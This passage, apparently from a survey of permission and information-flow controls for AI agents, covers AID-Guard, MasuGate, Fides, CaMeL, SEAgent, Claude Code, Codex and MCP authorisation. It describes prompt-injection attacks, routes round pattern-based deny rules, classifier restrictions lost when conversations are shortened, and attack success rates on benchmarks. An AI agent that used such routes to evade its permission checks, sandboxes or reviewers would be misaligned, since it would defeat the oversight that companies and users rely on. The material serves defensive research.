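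A payment and the withdrawal of its grant can arrive at almost the same moment, so the system needs a rule for which came first. CapLease records both in one ledger. If it records the withdrawal first, the payment cannot start. If it records the start of the payment first, it keeps following the payment under the original identifier until the payment concludes. Xu and colleagues ran 28,200 such races across CapLease and the comparison server and found no violations.

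The withdrawal must also apply to the agent's helpers. Becker's language can do this in one step, by removing every fact that depends on the one withdrawn. For example, ending a supervisor's role also ends the student roles that depend on it. Credentials that services check without consulting the ledger are harder to withdraw. Mission tokens, for instance, keep working for a few minutes after someone revokes the Mission.

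### AID-Guard: one effect or proof of none

If a payment request times out, refusing every further attempt prevents a double payment but may leave the supplier unpaid. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a protocol that addresses this by allowing a replacement only after establishing that the original request has had no effect and never will.

AID-Guard checks a request at three points before it sends anything. It first ties the request to the agent's session. It then uses up the user's approval, reserves one use and issues a credential that works once. Finally, the component that holds the real key or password claims that credential. At commitment, AID-Guard checks again that the request is exactly the one the user approved and that the relevant data at the provider has not changed. If an agent swapped the account number after approval, the request would fail this check.

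If the provider doesn't respond, the reservation stays in force and AID-Guard checks the payment's status with the provider. If the payment went through, AID-Guard records it and the task continues. If it didn't, AID-Guard must make sure the provider has permanently closed the old request before releasing the reservation or transferring it to one replacement request. Tong and colleagues call this closure a delivery fence. Without it, a delayed payment and its replacement could both succeed.

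Many services can't provide a fence. For these, AID-Guard leaves the reservation in place and allows neither a retry nor a replacement, so a person may have to find out what happened.

Tong and colleagues tested the protocol with two commercial services. In 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, every result matched their advance prediction. In a further 30 trials, they cancelled a payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected a late attempt to complete it, and then made one replacement. They also sent "confirm" and "cancel" at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation took effect every time, so these trials did not test what happens when a payment goes through just before its cancellation. The email service Resend produced no duplicates in ten trials, but it keeps identifiers for only 24 hours, so the fence lasts no longer than that.

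Another experiment assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. In these AgentDojo tests, the approved actions came from the benchmark's answers, so the results measure how well AID-Guard enforces a correct policy, not how easily a company could write one.

The strictest policy also stopped a lot of legitimate work. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks without protection and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls to a permitted tool with unapproved values. In a separate run, the models completed 22 and 26 tasks under a looser policy that accepted some variation and up to three uses, compared with 12 and 17 under the strict policy. The looser policy still blocked every attack, but allowing three uses would be a poor choice for a payment.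 AID-Guard also raised the median time for a successful operation from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds.

AID-Guard's design assumes that the computer it runs on, its database, the keys that sign approvals and the component that holds the credentials can be trusted. It also relies on the provider to honour identifiers and fences, and on the company to list every route by which an agent could cause an effect. The fence was among the parts of the protocol that Tong and colleagues removed in tests. Removing it caused no extra effects because the provider's own safeguards still worked, so the experiment does not show how much protection the fence adds.

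### MasuGate: shared limits among many agents

AID-Guard follows one approved action to its end. MasuGate, Peng and Wu's system, deals with many agents whose actions affect the same limits. A policy author might write:

```
deny transfer when
  spent(team, 24 hours) + amount > limit(team)
```

The engineers who run the payment system declare which stored facts the rule reads and which facts a transfer changes. MasuGate holds a lock on those facts from the check until the transfer commits. Two transfers that use the same team budget must run one at a time, even if they come from different bank accounts, while transfers for different teams can run in parallel.

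Peng and Wu call the resulting guarantee policy-state serialisability. It requires every decision and effect to match what would have happened if the operations had run one at a time, in some order that keeps an operation ahead of any that began after it finished. For example, if a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each try to spend 1, any such order allows one attempt and refuses the other, so a total of 11 credits spent would violate the guarantee.

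In the main test, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. A program that checked the total without locking it allowed 79.4 on average, and one that passed the total to the policy engine Cedar allowed 80.8. Cedar correctly evaluated the figures it received, but the total had changed by the time the transfers took place.

A single lock on the whole system would also enforce the budget, but it can be slower. When each operation involved 10 milliseconds of protected work, MasuGate completed 86.4 operations a second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. When operations involved almost no protected work, MasuGate was slightly slower than the single lock.

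Human approval makes the interval between check and effect much longer. If MasuGate only rechecks the budget after a manager approves a payment, another agent may spend the money first, causing the approved payment to fail. MasuGate's reservation mode sets the money aside while the manager decides. In a test with one payment awaiting approval, this mode refused a competing payment at once and let all 16 unrelated payments proceed.

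Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases in which scripted agents shared budgets and stock. They compared MasuGate with two governance systems, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent.

| System | Purchases completed | Purchases still valid when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, either mode | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit that its own component tracked. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, which could change between its decision and the purchase. The simulation used no language model, so it tests how shared limits are handled and not how real agents behave.

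MasuGate's guarantee depends on the engineers' declarations and the code behind them being correct. If the engineers forget to declare that a transfer changes the team budget, MasuGate does not lock the budget. The guarantee also does not cover an administrator's script that edits the budget directly. The prototype protects only effects in its own database, and Peng and Wu leave a protocol for outside services to future work. A company that pays through a bank would therefore need something like AID-Guard for the payment itself, even if MasuGate protected the budget.

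### The double payment

Suppose the bank paid the supplier, but its confirmation never reached the agent. The agent might then send the same request again, or replan and create a new request.

| Protection | Same request again | New request for the same invoice |
|---|---|---|
| No record of earlier payments | pays twice | pays twice |
| Reservations against a budget of 4,800 euros | second payment fails | second payment fails |
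| Reservations against a budget of 10,000 euros | pays twice | pays twice |
| Identifier created for each new request | bank returns the first result | pays twice |
| Record tied to the manager's approval | bank returns the first result | no second payment if the system recognises the match |

The tight budget works only because it equals the invoice total. If the first request had failed, the budget would also block the legitimate retry until someone confirmed that no money had moved.

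For ordinary invoices, a company can get much of this protection by deriving the operation identifier from the supplier and invoice number in its own register, so that the identifier stays the same however often the agent replans. This applies Becker's cheque rule to invoices, and it works only if the bank or payment service refuses to process the same identifier twice. It does not help if someone has registered the same invoice under two numbers, and an invoice payable in instalments needs a separate identifier for each instalment.

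## Disclosure: when permitted steps add up to a forbidden one

A leak may leave every record unchanged, unlike a double payment, which alters the bank balance twice. If the accounts agent opens the supplier file and emails it to someone outside the company, no money moves and the company still has its file, unaltered. A rule that only protects records from change would allow both steps, even though together they disclose a secret.

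As with the role rules, checking each call separately does not prevent a leak, because the task requires permission both to read the supplier's record and to send email. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) points out that an agent can combine two such permissions to leak data "without violating any individual permission". Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to send it. To enforce that difference, a system has to take the earlier read into account when it checks the email.

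### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control makes this connection by attaching restrictions to data and keeping them attached as programs copy, combine and summarise it. Each piece of data has a label. In one version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, the label is the set of people who may read the data. If R(x) and R(y) are the permitted readers of x and y, then anything derived from both has the label

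R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A summary of two documents can therefore go only to people who may read both. The system checks the label again at the point of sending. A message m may go to a set of recipients T only if

T ⊆ R(m)

where R(m) combines the labels of the text and every attachment.

For the invoice task, the labels might start like this:

| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Invoice | manager, clerk, colleague |
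| Supplier file | manager, clerk |
| Receipt, made from both | manager, clerk |

The receipt inherits the supplier file's restriction because the payments service used the supplier's account number to produce it. The system would therefore block the agent from emailing the receipt to the colleague, even though the manager asked it to.

Someone has to lift the restriction, which is called declassification. In Wei and Xiong's model this requires authority, so an agent cannot do it just because it would help finish the task. The finance manager, who is responsible for the supplier file, could confirm that receipts show only the last four digits of an account number, then approve a rule that adds the colleague as a reader of every receipt the payments service issues. The agent could then email the receipt to the colleague. If it also attached the supplier file, the message's permitted readers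 would shrink to the manager and the clerk, and the email would be blocked.

Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, so a system can refuse a payment that the agent chose after reading a stranger's email. Endorsement, the counterpart of declassification, lets someone with authority mark untrusted data as trusted.

These rules are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a given sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, everything the agent writes after reading the supplier file carries the file's label, so the system would block even a message to the colleague that said only "receipt attached".

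### Tracking values: CaMeL and Fides

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, reduce this problem by keeping restricted or untrusted data away from the model that makes decisions. In both, one model plans and calls tools, while a second reads documents but has no tools.

CaMeL's planning model writes its plan from the user's request alone. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks which values each result came from and checks the policy at every tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL could therefore pay an invoice and forward the receipt, but it could not read an inbox and choose its next step based on what it found there.

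Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, allows such choices at a price. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns data with labels attached.
2. If showing an item to the planning model would tighten the label on the whole conversation, Fides stores the item in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or ask the second model to process it, without seeing the contents.
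4. If the model needs to see the contents, it can open the variable, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy.

The accounts agent could pay the supplier using a variable that holds the account number, then attach the variable that holds the receipt. Its covering note would stay unrestricted because the agent would never read the supplier file. If it attached the variable containing the whole file, the attachment would carry the file's label and fail the check. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for Fides, the language model chooses which variables to open but has no part in the check, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that Fides leaves enforcement to the model.

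Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails the colleague only when a supplier's credit limit exceeds 50,000 euros, the arrival of an email reveals something about the limit. Preventing this would mean barring almost any publicly visible action after a tool had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their design also depends on the user, the models' configuration and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, and on the labels being accurate.

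Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after Costa and colleagues removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
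| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides relies on the checks for security and allowed 21 attacks without them. Hiding data in variables lets it complete some of the tasks it would otherwise lose, and a better model lets it complete more. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better.

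The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. A company labelling its own data would not have that list. In the tests, Fides also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so the completion figures are little guide to how much protecting secrets would reduce task completion.

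Kolluri and colleagues' policy for outgoing data allows a call if every recipient is a permitted reader *or* if the agent decided on the call without exposure to untrusted data. The second condition treats a release as intentional when no outsider could have influenced it. That is reasonable protection against prompt injection, but it doesn't stop an agent from attaching the wrong file by mistake. A company that wants to prevent such mistakes has to require that every recipient be a permitted reader on every call.

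*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks, but ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks with policies enforced. ELBA lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, subject to label checks. Fixing the plan in advance, as CaMeL does, doesn't protect every value in it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes how injected text can supply a false value to a step that CaMeL had legitimately planned.

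### Checking the history: SEAgent and Bounded Agents

Other systems check what the agent has already done instead of the values, and refuse any action that would complete a dangerous sequence.

SEAgent keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow for each transfer of information. Each tool has fixed labels, such as whether it returns personal data and how sensitive its operation is. A policy describes a forbidden path through the graph. One of them is, in effect:

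```
deny any path from tool A to send_email
when A returns personal data
and A has high sensitivity
```

The path may pass through any number of other agents. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks for a matching policy and blocks the call, allows it or asks the user. If no policy matches, it allows the call, so a dangerous path that nobody anticipated gets through. SEAgent also assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier and have correct labels. In its tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

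On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On ordinary tasks from the API-Bank benchmark, SEAgent raised no false alarms when one or two tools were needed, but raised them on 5.1 per cent of tasks that needed three or more. SEAgent's tool calls were correct slightly more often than the unprotected agent's on one-tool tasks (74.7 against 70.3 per cent) and less often on two-tool tasks (71.3 against 79.3 per cent).

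Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, uses a simpler record. It assigns each tool to an action type, such as "read" or "send externally", and an administrator lists the pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. Let H be the set of types the agent has already used and X the set of forbidden pairs. An action of type t may go ahead only if

{h, t} ∉ X for every h in H

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can then produce a forbidden outcome, provided that, for each forbidden outcome, X contains at least one pair of actions the outcome requires. Whichever action in the pair comes first is then in H, so the system refuses the other. The proof also requires the system to check actions one at a time and to keep X unchanged during the session.

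An attacker may be able to avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, for example by reading a file, writing its contents to another document and sharing that internally. The system can therefore also forbid ordered sequences of three or more operation types. It checks each session separately, so an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next gets past the check.

To test the system without relying on a model's resistance to manipulation, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, after the agent's first legitimate call. The system cut the success rate of attempts to send out data from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the task group, to zero. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in another benchmark, InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed a single pair from X, 39.9 per cent of those cases succeeded, which shows how much the proof's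 assumption about X matters.

On AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system reduced the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. But each domain in Muruaga's tests needed only three to nine forbidden pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

History checks record only the types of action an agent takes, so a company can adopt them without labelling every document. But the history is the same whether the agent emails the receipt or the supplier file. If X forbids reading followed by sending, the system blocks the receipt along with the supplier file. Muruaga lets a task's declared intent override a forbidden pair when it expressly authorises both actions. The invoice task authorises both, so the override would let the supplier file through as well as the receipt.

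### When labels spread too far

The main objection to information-flow control is that restrictions accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep. Each combination of data can remove permitted readers but never add any, so a long task may end with results that nobody else is allowed to see.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of agents that share a task. Any agent that received sensitive data was permanently restricted. The measure was the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under its label. With five agents and 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly.

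Direct links, more agents, and grouping the sensitive tools under a few agents all helped. But more agents mean more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Even the best arrangement left many calls restricted, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that some form of declassification is necessary. Their measure is pessimistic, because a restricted call isn't necessarily blocked. An agent can still email restricted data to someone who is allowed to read it.

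As a form of controlled release, Fides lets the planning model ask the second model a question about hidden data and limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy can treat this answer more leniently than free text because it carries so little information. But a 20-digit account number contains about 66 bits, so 67 yes-or-no answers could reveal it. The labels in Fides don't track this accumulation, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. A company would therefore need a separate limit on the number of questions.

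A one-bit answer can also cause a lot of damage. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a system queries a source to check whether a draft is approved for external release, and if the answer is "yes", confidential data leaves the organisation.

An agent can also plan around the restrictions. Prudentia, the policy-aware planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, can avoid opening a variable that would block a later step. It can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so one endorsement of an email listing ten jobs replaces ten approvals. Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than Fides without human help, and reduced the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

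The saving is risky because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction also makes that instruction trusted. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar option for declassification. Whether a secret may go to someone depends on the situation, so Prudentia still interrupts the user to approve the particular release of confidential data.

Kolluri and colleagues also question how researchers measure the drawbacks of label checks. In earlier studies, label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent, but those studies compared protected agents working without human help with unprotected agents that would be unsafe to leave unsupervised. Many products already ask for approval before consequential actions. Compared with that practice, even basic label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion.

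A third approach is to track influence more precisely. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually affected a model's output and drops the labels of the others. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got through. But the system depends on an estimate, and a missed influence could release a secret. *APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels and, when a check blocks the agent, searches for another route that the policy permits.

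### Disclosure as an effect with a recipient

The hard case arose because sending a copy changes no protected record. A system can handle this by including who has received what in its state. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) does this with a set of (data, recipient) pairs. Sending data d to recipient r is permissible only if (d, r) is in the allowed set.

Disclosure therefore fits an effect-based model, and the invoice grant in Wei and Xiong's form already listed one such pair, the receipt and the colleague. The difficulty is working out d. The system can identify an attached file from the call, but when the agent writes a message, the call contains only text, and nothing in it reliably indicates whether the text came from the supplier file. A complete effect contract would have to assume that the message could disclose anything the agent had read, so the system would refuse nearly every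 email.

An effect-based model also needs information-flow control, because labels are needed to determine which disclosure a particular message would make and whether the principal's grant allows it. Wei and Xiong therefore give their model a separate set of flow rules, which combine labels whenever an agent derives new data and compare the result with the grant before release.

Data labels are not enough on their own either. *Agenra* (2026) observes that a summary anyone may read can still be sent to the wrong person, so it combines labels with a task contract that checks the actual address and counts each recipient as a separate use of the permission.

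The combination works only while the labels stay with the data. MCP has no standard field for them, so they can disappear when an agent passes data to a tool on another server. Wei and Xiong treat unlabelled data as if it carried every restriction it might have picked up, which is safe but makes label creep worse.

### The supplier file in the email

The table assumes that the manager has approved releasing receipts to the colleague, and that only the manager and the clerk may read the supplier file. The last column covers an agent that copies the supplier's bank details into the message instead of attaching the file.

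| Rule | Receipt alone | Supplier file attached | Bank details in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role or CRUD permissions | passes | passes | passes |
| Effect rule that checks only attachments | passes | fails | passes |
| One label for the whole conversation, after the agent reads the file | fails | fails | fails |
| Fides, with permitted readers always required | passes if the file stays in a variable | fails | fails |
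| SEAgent, with supplier records marked personal and highly sensitive | fails | fails | fails |
| Bounded Agents, forbidding only reading followed by external email | passes | passes | passes |

Tracking separate values is the only method that gives the right result in all three columns. SEAgent's email policy stops the leak by blocking every email sent after the agent reads the supplier's record. The Bounded Agents rule is meant to keep data inside the company, so it allows any email to a colleague.

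For a task this predictable, the company can avoid most of the labelling work. If the payment tool looks up the bank details itself and the email tool can attach only a receipt, the agent never needs to open the supplier file and has nothing from it to disclose. Labelling is worth the effort when an assistant must read confidential files and then write to people about them, because these restrictions would prevent it from doing its job.

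## How tool permissions are designed in deployed agents

A company that wants such controls today has to assemble them from existing products. The most developed permission systems belong to coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's own computer, where a single command can delete a project or upload a password. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both place ordinary software between the language model and its tools to decide which calls run. Most of their rules concern files and commands, but both also control tools the agent reaches through MCP, which could include a payment tool.

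### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the user confirm it, and a deny rule blocks it. Each rule names a tool and can add a pattern. For example, Bash is the tool that runs commands, and `Bash(git log *)` covers every command that starts with "git log".

Anthropic's agent checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)` and an employee allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, the listing command stays blocked. An allow rule therefore can't exempt one command from a broader ban, but anyone who finds a deny rule knows that no allow rule elsewhere overrides it. An add-on called a mod can still approve a denied call, but only on a computer with neither company-managed settings nor a company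 login.

Permission rules can come from the company, the user or the project, and a denial from any of them overrides permission from the others. If a downloaded project contains its own rules, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately but ignores the allow rules until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Progent also distinguishes changes that narrow an agent's authority from changes that widen it.

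In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Claude Code therefore uses the same syntax for capability gating and per-call authorisation, which Mellafe Zuvic separated.

Pattern matching is a weak way to control commands because the same command can be written in many ways. A rule that blocks `git push *` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

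The finance manager could not write the earlier payment rule, with its fixed account and amount, as a Claude Code setting. For built-in tools, deny and ask rules can match the value of one parameter, but allow rules cannot, because one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. In a settings file, rules for MCP tools cannot refer to parameters at all. To enforce the payment rule, someone would have to write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can check the arguments. A hook can block a call that the rules allow, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule.

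### Permission modes

A permission mode sets what happens to calls that no rule covers. Anthropic offers six.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | research for a plan, but no edits until the user approves it |
| Manual | reading project files and running recognised read-only commands |
| Accept edits | the same, plus file changes inside the project |
| Auto | most actions, if a second model approves them |
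| Don't ask | what Manual mode would run, plus pre-approved calls; the rest fail |
| Bypass permissions | nearly everything |

Deny rules apply in all six permission modes. Plan, Manual and Accept edits differ mainly in the types of operation they allow. Accept edits also covers the command that deletes files, so a user who takes "edit" to mean changing text may allow more than they intended.

Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. It comes closest to a purpose rule, because the second model, called a classifier, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic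 therefore recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. By default, commands on a user's computer can change files only in the project folder and cannot use the network. Within that folder, the subfolder that holds Codex's settings is read-only, so the agent can't loosen its restrictions by editing those settings.

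The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to every program that a command starts. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file of passwords covers only the built-in file tools and commands that name the file, so the agent could still write a short Python script that opens it. A sandbox that excludes the file would block that script. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's sandbox together with the rules.

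Sandboxes are effect-based controls that need no effect contracts, because an operating system can block a program's attempt to open a file or contact another computer as it happens.

Sandboxing works only for effects that pass through the operating system. When the accounts agent instructs a bank's server to pay a supplier, the money moves on the bank's computers, outside any sandbox on the agent's machine. A network rule limits where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex agents contact expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a rule would not stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an expected site that accepts uploads.

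Codex's cloud version also removes passwords and keys after they have been used to set up the project and before the agent starts work, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them.

Both products combine all four models, although neither has roles in the formal sense.

| Element | Closest model |
|---|---|
| Company-managed settings; Codex's named permission profiles | role |
| Rules for tools and commands; plan and read-only modes | operation type |
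| Claude Code's auto mode | purpose, with some effects |
| Sandbox | effect, for local files and network connections |

OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a permission profile as a named set of file and network rules, such as one that lets Codex inspect a project but not change it. A company could create one profile for each job it gives an agent, much as it defines roles for employees.

### How MCP grants access

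An MCP server can require authorisation before anyone uses its tools, but the protocol leaves this optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases the process on OAuth. For the accounts agent, it might go like this:

1. The agent's software contacts the records server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, such as "records:read".
2. The software sends the finance manager's browser to the authorisation server, where she signs in and approves the scope.
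3. The software receives a token that works only with the records server, and includes it in every later request.
4. The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details. The server refuses again and names a further scope, "records:write".
5. The software asks for a new token that covers both scopes.

An MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server and must not pass on tokens issued for other services. These rules make it harder for a malicious server to use the manager's authority elsewhere.

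The last two steps are known as step-up authorisation. Unlike a task-bound grant, this tends to expand the agent's authority during the task, because each new request includes the scopes the software asked for before. If the attempt to change the bank details came from an injected instruction, the manager would receive a request for "records:write", perhaps with little explanation. A company can avoid relying on her answer by configuring its authorisation server never to issue that scope to the invoice agent.

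Scopes are as coarse here as elsewhere in OAuth, the problem McGuinness's Mission draft addresses. But a server may look at a call's arguments to decide which scope the call needs. The payments server could, for instance, require a separate scope for payments above 1,000 euros.

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version of the protocol without sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model includes it in later calls. For servers with authentication, the specification describes a handle as a name rather than a capability, so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket. If the number alone granted access, anyone who tricked the model into revealing it could use the basket.

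### What tools report about themselves

A tool's supplier can add four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, that describe the tool's effects. Under the specification, a missing label defaults to the answer that implies more risk.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | no |
| Destructive | Might it overwrite or delete, and not just add? | yes |
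| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | no |
| Open-world | Does it deal with anything outside a closed system? | yes |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients, the software that connects an agent to servers, to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete files. The post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a safeguard works only when a label is true, it belongs in the authorisation layer or the sandbox. According to the post, most clients in practice treat a server as trusted if the user chose to install it, and make no finer distinction.

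Annotations are much less precise than AGAC's effect contracts, and even accurate ones can mislead. A payment tool adds a new payment and deletes nothing, so its supplier could fairly label it non-destructive. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would let the agent spend 4,800 euros without asking. Similarly, the idempotent label covers a second call with the same arguments, but not the new request an agent may create after a timeout.

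Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting labels, because a dishonest supplier gains little by making a harmless tool look dangerous. Labels that call for more caution are therefore fairly safe to believe, but a label that removes an approval prompt needs to come from a trustworthy source.

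The danger also depends on which tools the agent can combine. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction and send the attacker private data. The accounts agent has all three, because it reads supplier records, opens invoices written by outsiders and sends email. Labels on individual tools cannot show this combination, because it arises only when a user connects the tools. When the post appeared, developers had proposed five additions to the protocol, several of which would help software recognise such combinations.

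### Servers that skip the check

Many public MCP servers do not authenticate callers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 replied correctly. Of these, 40.55 per cent offered their tools without authentication, 30.45 per cent used OAuth and 29 per cent used a fixed token or key.

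The first figure overstates the danger somewhat, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But a company had meant one of them for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could read more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

The study also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, with 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 servers were not a random sample, because the test worked only on servers that let new client software register itself automatically. The study also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected.

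Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6 per cent of the servers tested. The July version of MCP discourages this method in favour of another, but servers can keep using it for now. A second study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found authentication weaknesses in 380 of the 414 servers it audited.

A server that doesn't identify its callers can't apply a role, a scope or a task-bound grant, because each of these belongs to a particular principal. The company therefore has to either put its own enforcement point in front of such a server or avoid connecting the server to anything important.

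Official guidance is at an early stage. Wei and Xiong report that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, has begun work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. They also cite a US National Security Agency report that identifies authentication and authorisation as open gaps in MCP. OpenAI's guidance for companies, as they describe it, calls for identifiable agents whose authority is limited to a task. Wei and Xiong object that none of this guidance defines authority precisely enough to check whether a system complies.

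Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name two main unsolved problems: enforcing permissions while an agent works, and limiting the combined effect of a series of permitted actions. Claude Code's written rules do little about the second problem because they match each call separately.

### The case for approval prompts

The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that client software should show the user a call's inputs before sending them. The person usually knows things that aren't in any rule. For example, a finance manager may remember that a supplier changed banks last month, or that she cancelled an order yesterday.

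There is some evidence that approval prompts work. In Yan's study of 113 people, the group that approved or refused every action blocked about six percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the group with automatic review, though a gap that small could be due to chance in a study of this size.

An approval prompt is more useful when it contains facts that the agent does not control. The July version of MCP allows a server to pause a call and ask the user a question. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. A payments server could ask the user to confirm an account number taken from its own records. It would still rely on the agent's software to pass the question to a person and return that person's answer.

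### The case against them

*How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide on the website fast.io, attributes to Anthropic's engineers the finding that developers approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. The guide takes this as a sign of carelessness, but a perfectly attentive person would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. Yan's results are more worrying, because participants approved most of the unrequested actions that their own rules made the system ask about.

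*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at OpenAI when Codex asked for approval too often. Some users switched to full access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Others approved commands they did not fully understand. A sizeable minority wrote a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python script can do almost anything the user can, that rule removed most of the protection.

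These failures arise when the system requires approval for many routine actions and the user can turn the requests off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies to respond to frequent requests by adjusting the sandbox to allow common safe work. For example, they can give the agent write access to a folder it uses every day.

### Automatic reviewers and their error rates

Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It runs only when the main agent tries to do something that requires approval, such as leaving the sandbox.

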